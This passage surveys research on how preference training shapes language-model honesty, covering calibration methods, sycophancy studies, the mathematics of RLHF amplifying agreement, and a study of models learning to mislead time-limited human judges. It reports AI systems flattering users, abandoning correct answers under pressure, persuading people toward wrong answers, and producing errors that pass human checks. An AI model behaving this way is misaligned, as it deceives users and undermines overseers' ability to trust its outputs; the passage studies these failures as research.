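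There are also far fewer of them. One way to combine the two effects is to add up the belief that the reader places in false answers:

- Original model: 32 errors × 0.49 = 15.7
- After LACIE: 17 errors × 0.64 = 10.9

Misplaced belief falls by about 30%. With T right answers and F wrong ones accepted, the total is F × T / (T + F), which always falls when F falls and T stays the same. Premise C4 of the credibility argument therefore fails for LACIE, although C3 holds because the model's false answers gain credibility. Strictly, C4 is about accuracy, which hardly changed among the answers that the model gave. The added credibility was offset instead by the model marking more of its errors as doubtful.

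The total number of accepted errors could still rise if people use the better model more. It would return to 32 if they asked 1.9 times as many questions. They might also use the model for decisions they would not have trusted it with before. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer loses 1.5 times as much as acting on a right one gains, so an answer is only worth acting on if it has at least a 60% chance of being right. A reader who knows both models' track records would act on nothing the original model said. They would act on all 47 accepted answers from the trained model, gaining 30 units and losing 25.5. That is a net gain of 4.5 units, but the training has also taken them from no harmful actions to 17. If the losses fall on somebody else, such as a doctor's patient, being right 64% of the time may not justify acting on the answers.

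### Calibrating long answers through a reader's forecasts

LACIE's listener gives a single yes or no to a short answer, but a paragraph contains many claims, and a reader may later need only one of them to answer a question nobody anticipated. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines calibration by the forecasts a reader makes using the text. The reader sees the text z and a related question x, and makes a forecast f(x, z) that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if these forecasts are calibrated.

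The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers sample many paragraphs on the same topic from Llama 2 7B, another small model, and have a stronger model summarise them. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the summary states high confidence in Alt-J and mentions Blur as unlikely. Llama then learns to write such summaries directly. In the second stage it writes new paragraphs, a reader forecasts the answer to a trivia question from each one, and the reward is

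R = log f(x, z)_y,

the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer y. (This is a scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities.) A human reader would be too slow for millions of paragraphs, so a trained model does the reading. One part of it lists the candidate answers in the paragraph, and another assigns a probability to each.

Band and colleagues compared the calibrated model with a version that they had rewarded only for including the correct answer. The calibrated version was at least as accurate, and human readers' forecasts based on its paragraphs had a much lower calibration error. It also used a wide range of confidence levels, so it was not just stating its average accuracy everywhere. Its calibration error was comparable to that of methods based on GPT-4, although it got far more facts wrong than they did.

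One of its biographies, of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, is an example of calibrated but poorly informed text. The model gives 75% confidence that he was chief designer for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren", and lists Ireland and Scotland as possible birthplaces. Byrne is South African. The hedge reflects the model's uncertainty, but a reader who takes it at face value will still believe that Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland.

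The definition also depends on the reader. Text calibrated for someone who takes "I think" to mean 60% confidence will mislead someone who takes it to mean 85%. This is a practical problem because readers of English and Japanese respond differently to the same kinds of hedge. Band and colleagues also told their readers to ignore what they already knew, which readers outside the laboratory don't do. The economic models below show what can happen as a result.

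### The ranking without its truth label

Both methods depend on someone knowing the right answer during training. LACIE's ranking gives five kinds of training pair, in equal numbers. If the researchers had no truth labels and could only prefer accepted answers to rejected ones, the pairs would change as follows:

| Better answer in LACIE | Worse answer in LACIE | Preference without the truth label |
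| --- | --- | --- |
| right, accepted | wrong, accepted | none |
| wrong, rejected | right, rejected | none |
| right, accepted | right, rejected | the same |
| wrong, rejected | wrong, accepted | reversed |
| right, rejected | wrong, accepted | reversed |

Only one of the five kinds of pair still has the same training effect as before, and in two of them the preferred answer is now a wrong one that the listener believed. The speaker, the listener and the DPO step are unchanged, but they now train the model to sound sure whatever it says. The effect is similar in Band and colleagues' formula. The reward cannot be calculated without the true answer y, and a developer who rewarded the reader's certainty instead would get a model that makes readers certain.

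El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models for success with simulated audiences of customers, voters and social-media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, while vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%, even though El and Zou had explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful. Because the audiences were simulated, the percentages may not carry over to people, but the rise in deception is what the table predicts when only acceptance counts.

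### Four ways the label can fail

In ordinary RLHF the label often comes from a rater's opinion, and raters can share a misconception. If 70% of them believe a popular falsehood, a model that states it firmly averages 0.4 points under LACIE's scoring, while one that hedges it averages −0.05. Stating the truth firmly averages −0.4, and hedging it averages 0.55. The best policy is therefore to state the falsehood firmly and hedge the truth. Anyone who checked this model's calibration against the same raters' labels would find nothing wrong. LACIE avoids the problem by taking its labels from an answer list, which somebody had to check beforehand.

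Even when the label is accurate, the listener can be a poor stand-in for people. Wang, White and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, using a game in which a speaker model describes one of three pictures of coloured shapes so that a listener model can pick it out. When the speaker could use only the game's 15 words, it succeeded in 90% of new games with the listener it had trained with and in 80% with unfamiliar listeners. When it could use about 51,000 word pieces, it succeeded in 94% of new games with its own listener but in only 36% with unfamiliar ones, barely better than random guessing. Only about 1% of what it produced with this larger vocabulary related to shapes and colours. Its listener had responded confidently to strings it had never seen, and the speaker had found strings that happened to produce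 the right choice.

Wang and colleagues addressed this by training the speaker against up to 30 listeners at once. Each listener had been trained on different data, so their predictions differed on nonsense, and the average prediction was appropriately uncertain. This closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar listeners.

LACIE had less room for this kind of exploitation because the speaker wrote all the answers in its training pairs before training started. Its human test also checked the simulated listener. The results for people and the simulation agreed on false accepts but differed on right answers. After training, the simulated listener accepted far fewer right answers, while people accepted about as many as before. Band and colleagues' model does write new text during training, so they added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

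A third possibility is that the labels cover one topic and the user asks about another. Here the evidence is fairly encouraging. After training on trivia, LACIE raised Mistral-7B's truthfulness score from 0.27 to 0.55 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, although its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90 because it declined to answer more often. Band and colleagues' calibration carried over from trivia to science exams, biomedical questions and biographies, and *LoVeC* also reports gains on data unlike its training set. However, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that training which rewards only correct answers often worsens calibration and leads to more false answers in other domains, because it does not penalise guessing. Adding a score for stated confidence to the reward fixed this in their experiments.

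However, all of these tests use questions with known answers so that researchers can score them. Nobody can check advice about a career or a marriage in the same way. If a model learns from trivia to sound sure whenever it produces an answer easily, it may also sound sure on subjects where easy answers are often wrong.

Finally, someone can supply false labels on purpose. LACIE ranks answers by whatever labels it is given, so a person who swapped the labels would get a model that asserts falsehoods firmly and hedges the truth. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) put this trick to a benign use, training a "sneaky" model to write convincing solutions with subtle errors so that a second model, the verifier, could learn to catch them. During training, the errors became more localised and harder for people to spot in limited time. The verifier, which unlike the human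 readers was trained to catch such errors, improved as well, and the sneaky model needed more and more training steps to find a wrong solution that would get past it.

Someone who wants to mislead people may not need to train a model. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade people to choose right or wrong answers on a quiz. It was more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to persuade. People's accuracy rose when it argued for right answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones. The researchers think it may have succeeded by expressing more conviction than the humans.

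### Why a source that wants trust tells people what they expect

Unlike LACIE's listener, a person sees the answer and will compare it with what they already believe. In the economics paper *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005; journal version 2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this comparison gives a source a reason to agree with its audience, even when the audience wants only the truth.

Take a listener who gives claim A an 80% chance of being true and thinks it equally likely that a source is reliable or unreliable. A reliable source is always right, and an unreliable one tosses a coin. From the listener's point of view, a reliable source would report A with a probability of 80%, and an unreliable one with a probability of 50%. If the source does report A, Bayes' rule gives

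Pr(reliable | reports A) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62.

If it reports the opposite, the calculation is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29.

| | Source reports A | Source reports the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the source, from 50% | 62% | 29% |
| Belief in A, from 80% | 92% | 57% |

Now suppose A is false. The listener thinks India was the largest rice producer in 2020, but the source knows it was China. A reliable source will always say it was China, and each time the listener's trust in it will drop to 29%. The listener will still think A is more likely than not. Their trust drops because they have reasoned correctly, from the evidence they had, that a surprising report is more likely to come from a bad source, not because they want to be flattered.

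In the full model the weaker source is better than a coin toss. A high-quality news firm always learns the truth and reports it. A normal firm receives evidence that is right with probability π, and chooses what to report. Readers give A a probability θ, which is at least one half and below π. If the truth never comes out, readers can judge a firm only by how often it reports what they expect. A high-quality firm would report A with probability θ, so in equilibrium a normal firm has to do the same. Honest reporting would fall short of this, because its errors pull its reports towards fifty-fifty. The firm makes up the difference by reporting A in some cases where its evidence is against A. The share of such cases is

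(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π].

With θ = 0.8 and π = 0.9, this comes to 0.06 / 0.26, or about 23%. In those cases, the firm reports A even though the evidence gives a 69% probability that A is false. The bias is zero when θ is one half. It grows as readers' opinions become stronger and shrinks as the firm becomes more accurate.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's other main result is that the incentive weakens if readers may later discover the truth. A firm whose report turns out to be false loses all its reputation, since high-quality firms never err. Continuing the example, suppose readers start with 50% trust in a firm that shares their view of A and wants the highest average trust. The firm's evidence suggests that A is false, and readers expect honest reporting. If readers never learn the truth, reporting A leaves trust at 52% and reporting the opposite leaves it at 43%, so the honest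 report leaves trust about 8 points lower. If they do learn the truth, trust rises to 53% if the firm was right and falls to zero if it was wrong. The honest report has a 69% chance of being right and the biased one 31%, so the honest report now leaves trust about 20 points higher on average. The firm therefore reports honestly when the chance of discovery is above about 30%. Below that, the bias grows as discovery becomes less likely.

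The model therefore predicts little bias about the weather or football scores, and more about foreign wars or the effects of tax policy. Competing outlets can also reduce bias by exposing each other's mistakes. Gentzkow and Shapiro note two findings that fit the model but don't prove it: local sports columnists do not excessively favour their home teams in their forecasts, and television coverage of Bush and Gore in 2000 was more even-handed in more competitive markets.

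It is also hard to tell whether people trust sources that agree with them because they like agreement, or because they want accuracy and judge sources by what they already think. In one survey, nearly 30% of conservatives but fewer than 15% of liberals said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. Either motive would produce this gap. The difference matters for remedies, because discovering the truth later helps only if people care whether they were misled.

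Training on ratings can have the same effect on a language model as the need to protect a reputation has on a newspaper. A rater who can't check an answer may trust it more when it fits their expectations, and so rate it higher. If they rate it straight after the conversation, they can catch only the errors they already know enough to recognise.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the rating comes later. They trained small models as shopping advisers for simulated customers. Only the adviser could see each product's features. A customer who bought a product without the feature they needed got a utility of −1, one who bought nothing got 0, and one who bought a suitable product got up to 1, depending on the price. When customers rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell below zero. One adviser said that two televisions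 had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers rated the advice after learning how their purchase had turned out, satisfaction and utility rose together, and an adviser trained on these ratings said that no set had 8K.

This method uses simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do limited damage as long as the adviser's reply cannot influence the simulation, because the adviser then gains nothing by raising false hopes. They also report better decisions and higher satisfaction in a study with human participants. The outcome is easy to define for a purchase, but much harder for a political opinion or a diagnosis that nobody follows up.

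### Prendergast's yes men

Pay can encourage agreement, as reputation can. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers a worker whose pay depends on a supervisor's judgement. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model using a boss who wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a machine. The boss has a rough estimate and pays an employee to find a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

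Such pay encourages effort, because careless employees tend to report figures further from the boss's. But it also gives an employee who has some idea of the boss's figure a reason to shift their report towards it. Someone who finds 14 and suspects that the boss thinks 10 may report 12, and the boss loses part of the information they were paying for. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty.

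The employee in this model has to guess what the boss thinks. Users of a chat assistant often state their opinion in the prompt.

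## How preference training turns rater bias into agreement

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues measured how much an assistant's reply changes when the prompt reveals what the user thinks. Their study was the first broad evidence of sycophancy in assistants that the public was using. It covered five of them (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) and four tasks:

| Task | What the user added | Result |
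| --- | --- | --- |
| Comment on an argument, poem or mathematical solution | "I really like" it, or "I really dislike" it | The comments became more positive or more negative to match |
| Answer a factual question | "I think the answer is [a wrong answer], but I'm really not sure" | Accuracy fell by up to 27 percentage points (Llama 2) |
| Stand by an answer | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | The assistants changed between 32% (GPT-4) and 86% (Claude 1.3) of their answers |
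| Explain a famous poem | The wrong poet's name | The assistants often repeated the wrong name, although they gave the right one when asked directly |

After an objection, the assistants moved from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. Their stated confidence barely reflected these changes. GPT-4 changed about a third of its answers, but its average stated confidence was 98.9% both before and after the objection.

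All five assistants are long out of date. The study also examined why they behaved this way, and those findings depend more on the people who rated the answers than on the models.

### What raters and reward models chose

To find out what raters reward, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label their 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these labels. On new pairs it was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest.

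The researchers also compared replies that agreed with a user's mistake with replies that corrected it. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote or generated three replies to each. One was a bare correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me"), one corrected the user and explained why, and one argued convincingly that the user was right. To make the agreeing replies persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

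The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence that the model rewards agreement itself, because the bare correction gives no reasons and any detailed reply might have scored higher. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing reply. But on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

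Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each reply that agreed with a misconception to one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had stated the misconceptions themselves, so the test was fairly favourable to human raters.

Premise A2 of the approval argument, that raters on average prefer agreement to correction, is therefore false for this set as a whole. It may still be true for particular prompts, and a model trained on the ratings can learn to behave differently on those prompts.

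### From choices to scores

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how raters' choices affect what a model says. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that reward models commonly use to turn choices into scores:

Pr(a rater picks y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two replies to it, r(x, y) is the score of reply y, and exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. If P is the share of raters who pick y, the formula can also be written as

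r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = ln[P / (1 − P)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. The right-hand side is known as the log-odds of P.

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds their mistaken belief that it does. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies have another. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 62% of the time, the reward for agreeing replies is higher by ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. Comparisons between two replies of the same kind do not affect this gap.

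### How training acts on the gap

RLHF then changes the model so that its replies score higher, but usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training chooses the distribution of replies π that maximises

(average reward under π) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

The starting model's distribution is π_base. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_base and is zero if the two are identical. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder towards high scores.

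The best possible solution has a simple form:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z.

The formula multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's replies.

In the muscle example, this multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.49β). What happens next depends heavily on how often the model agreed before:

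| Agreement before training | At β = 1 | At β = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | 7% |
| 30% | 41% | 75% |
| 90% | 94% | 98% |

Every row uses the same raters and scores. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, training has few agreeing replies to make more common. If raters instead chose the agreeing reply 38% of the time, the gap would be −0.49, and a model that started out agreeing 30% of the time would agree 21% of the time at β = 1 and 6% at β = 4.

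A small bias can therefore have a large effect. In the analysis of 15,000 pairs, the strongest features raised a reply's chance of winning to about 56%, other things being equal. A preference of that size for agreement gives a gap of 0.24, which would take the model from 30% to 53% at β = 4. (The analysis covered all kinds of prompt, so the preference on false beliefs may be larger or smaller.)

Real replies have many different scores, even when they take the same side. For this general case, let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. Shapira and colleagues prove that

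change in the agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance over the starting model's replies. It is positive when agreeing replies tend to have larger values of exp(βr) than the others. If p is the share of replies that agreed before training, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing replies and m₀ the average among correcting ones. In the muscle example at β = 1, if correcting replies score zero, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.63 − 1) / 1.19, or about 0.11. That is the rise from 30% to 41%. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model agrees half the time and shrinks to nothing when it always or never agrees.

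When optimisation pressure is weak (β is small), exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change in agreement is approximately β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap. Agreement on a prompt therefore rises if the average agreeing reply scores higher than the average correcting one, and falls if it scores lower.

### Rare replies with extreme scores

Under strong pressure, the average gap can wrongly predict whether agreement rises or falls, because exp(βr) gives very large weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a case in which a few correcting replies score far above everything else. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 99% of correcting replies score 0 and the other 1% score 5. The average gap is 0.95 in favour of agreement. A model that starts at 30% agreement rises to 39% at β = 0.5, as the gap suggests, but falls to about 1% at β = 2, because the few high-scoring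 corrections then carry most of the weight.

The same thing can happen in the other direction. Swapping the two groups makes most agreeing replies score badly, but one in a hundred scores 5. Agreement first falls to 22% at β = 0.5 and then climbs to 93% at β = 2. A developer who measured only the average gap would have expected training to remove the problem. Replies like the persuasive ones in the misconception test, each picked from 4,096 attempts, could cause this rise.

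### From rater bias to the gap

The muscle example used a single preference rate, but raters' preferences vary from pair to pair. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply to a prompt, Shapira and colleagues find the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. They summarise the bias on that prompt as the average of these log-odds, weighted by how often the starting model gives each reply. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the reward gap.

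The reward gap between agreement and correction depends on the average log-odds that agreement wins, so it can be negative even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 62% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only once in 200 comparisons. Raters then choose agreement in about 56% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.49 − 0.1 × 5.29, or about −0.09. Because the gap is slightly negative, weak training would reduce agreement.

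Raters' preferences may also be inconsistent in ways that no set of scores can reproduce. If the fitted model's predicted win rates are off by ε on average, and all the rates lie between δ and 1 − δ, the gap is at least the bias (the average log-odds) minus ε / [δ(1 − δ)]. With rates between 10% and 90% and an average error of two percentage points, a bias of 0.49 guarantees a gap of at least 0.27. If the average error is above about 4.4 points, the same bias no longer guarantees a positive gap. The paper gives an example with four replies in which the bias is positive and the gap is negative.

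This bias favours the user's view, whichever side of a question the user takes. Raters could prefer answers that agree with a user who thinks a policy is working, and also answers that agree with a user who thinks it is failing. Collecting comparisons from both sides of a debate would not remove the bias, because the reward model could still learn to score agreement highly.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. They may choose the reply that seems more supportive of the user, even if they know it is wrong. Or they may share the user's misconception and choose the reply they believe. The second reason applies most strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as with live user ratings. The researchers therefore conjecture that training on these ratings produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent raters,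 but they did not test this.

### How often the gap is positive

To measure the gap, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief or an "Are you sure?" challenge. They generated 128 replies to each prompt, telling the model to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. They then scored the replies with three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

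Agreeing replies scored higher on average than correcting replies on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts. Correcting replies scored higher on the rest.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain. The two sets of replies came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone and length as well as in agreement. The researchers acknowledge that a reward model might be favouring an encouraging style, and they did not control for length or sentiment. One of their sample prompts asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that would not reinforce a dangerous false belief. The reward models are also small compared with many that companies use.

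The researchers then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of selection. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, and a larger N means stronger optimisation pressure. With N = 32, replies at the 99th percentile of scores become about 23 times as common as they were before selection, while replies with a median score are almost never selected.

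The replies came from a different model than the one used to measure the gaps. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. The gap therefore reflected something about the prompts that carried over to another model's replies.

On this evidence, preference training makes a model converge on agreement only for prompts where agreement scores better, and only if the model sometimes agrees to begin with. An overall average can hide this. Suppose that 35% of prompts have a gap of 0.49, the rest have a gap of −0.49, and the model starts at 30% agreement on all of them. At β = 4, it agrees 75% of the time on the positive prompts and 6% on the others. The average is still 30%, but three times out of four, the model now tells users with certain misconceptions that they are right.

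This may partly explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues found when they optimised replies for the scores of Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-N selection, with N up to 32, reduced two kinds of sycophancy: accepting a wrong answer the user suggested and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, repeating the user's mistakes and giving feedback biased towards the user's taste both became more common. In another training run, which used an older reward model, biased feedback and wrong answers increased, while repeating mistakes showed no clear trend. Only biased feedback increased in both runs.

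A simple reading of the theory does not easily explain why repeated mistakes became less common when the reward model was used to select responses but more common when the same reward model was used for training. However, the two experiments started from different models, and reinforcement learning used its own mix of prompts, so the average gap may have differed between them.

Selection also cannot choose a reply that the model never writes. In another test, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception and kept the one a judge rated best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies chosen by Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic. The figure was still about 25% for an ideal judge that always picked a truthful reply if there was one.

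### What the mathematics leaves out

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give any reply any score, and training that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and training stops short of the optimum or produces replies that score well for reasons no rater intended.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, which may matter more in practice. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit it learns on one kind can spread to others. If agreement scores well on questions of taste, the model might start to agree more on questions of fact. Corrections could spread in the same way. The theory gives the direction of each prompt's effect on the model, but not how these effects combine.

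The researchers compared one model before and after RLHF, and the trained version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. If only 30–40% of prompts favour agreement, the overall increase could have arisen because those prompts had larger gaps or more room for agreement to grow, or because the habit spread to other prompts. Comparing one pair of models can't separate these explanations. The researchers also derived a penalty on agreement that would stop the increase.

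### Agreement before preference training

The theory describes how preference training changes a model's rate of agreement, but not where the initial rate came from. The starting model in Shapira and colleagues' experiments had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. SFT follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

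*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews a years-long dispute over whether base models are sycophantic. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) also found it in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, and found that instruction tuning increased it. But when a researcher writing as nostalgebraist repeated one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's models in 2023, the base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

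Yao and colleagues think the studies were partly measuring different things. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families at different stages of training. For each question they recorded the model's lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer against a particular wrong one. They then added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and measured the push, which is how much the sentence reduced the lead. The model switches to the wrong answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

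If a model assigns 80% probability to the right answer and 10% to the one the user suggests, the log of their ratio is ln(8), or about 2.1. A user's claim that lowers this by 1.5 leaves the right answer more likely. For another model that assigns them 50% and 25%, the log ratio is only 0.7, so the same shift changes its answer. Counting changed answers would make the first model look more independent, although the user's claim shifted both by the same amount.

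Post-training (all training after pretraining) made the lead roughly two to twenty times as large but barely improved accuracy on most of the tests. Released models therefore changed their answers less often, though they gave the user's claim no less weight. Base models already ranked sources much as the released models did, for example giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Of 200 such comparisons between base and released models, 196 went in the same direction.

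A sentence that only mentioned an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect on the models that a professor's endorsement had, so some of their apparent agreement is not deference. In base models, much of it may just be a tendency to repeat what is in the prompt.

The results were different when the user objected during a conversation. After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they had given with the highest confidence. This tendency to give in was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest in the SFT version and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every training stage.

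Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models, again including Tülu 3, through training with three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The Perez questions measure agreement with a user's opinions, where 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT measures whether advice protects the user's self-image, for example by validating them or avoiding direct guidance. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

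| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
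| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

After SFT, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The biggest increase after SFT, nearly 12 points for OLMo 3 on the Perez questions, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is not meant to depend on raters' approval.

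The high SycEval scores for base models seem to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly kept their answers, but the two tests differ. SycEval presents a series of increasingly strong rebuttals, ending with citations, and another model grades the written replies. Yao and colleagues used a single objection without reasons and measured the probabilities of the answer letters. Base models are not built for conversation, so how they respond to a user depends heavily on the test set-up.

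Other work places part of the behaviour even earlier. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that followed OLMo 2 through pretraining and found that a suggested answer began to influence the model within the first few billion tokens (the word pieces models learn from).

These findings count against the claim that RLHF is the main origin of sycophancy, but they are compatible with the reweighting formula. If SFT leaves a model agreeing 90% of the time on some prompts, a gap of 0.49 raises agreement by only about four percentage points at β = 1, compared with eleven for a model that starts at 30%. The averages in the table may also hide prompts that moved in opposite directions. Preference training could have lowered the high scores but mostly did not. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues remark that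 a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each training example produced it. Examples from SFT and preference training scored about equally on average, but SFT had 7 to 43 times as many examples and included the four highest-scoring datasets for every model. These datasets contained many cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the measure may partly reflect a friendly tone. Within the preference data, the replies marked as better scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, which is consistent with the approval argument.

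The most important limitation is that advanced models generated a sizeable share of the SFT examples, and those models had themselves gone through preference training. Even before its own preference training begins, a small open model that imitates these examples could pick up habits that the larger models learned from human approval. To rule this out, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with examples written only by people or by models that had never trained on preferences.

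## How training on approval makes wrong answers harder to spot

Sycophancy depends on the user revealing what they think. But a model can also win approval for a wrong answer when the prompt contains no opinion, as long as the person judging the answer doesn't notice the mistake.

Suppose a share q of a model's answers is right, and raters approve a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is

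qa + (1 − q)b.

Training can raise approval by making the model right more often, or by leading raters to approve more of its correct answers or more of its wrong ones. Only the first change makes the model more accurate. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time, and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they approve 60% overall. With the other figures unchanged, approval would rise to 70% if the model were right 75% of the time, or if raters approved 60% of its wrong answers. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will tend to favour whichever is easier to learn.

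### Comparing approval with correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. It distinguishes whether an answer is correct from whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and both from the automatic score that training uses in place of that person's judgement. Developers want correct answers, but checking them fully throughout training is too expensive.

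The first task was reading comprehension. Given a question about a long passage, the model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B for this with two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on such arguments, given without a time limit. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

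In the second task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs for difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people checked programs. People typically wrote two or three simple tests. Training therefore rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. Passing those two tests correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

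Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the results. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and correct verdicts earned them more money.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False accepts, before → after |
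| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
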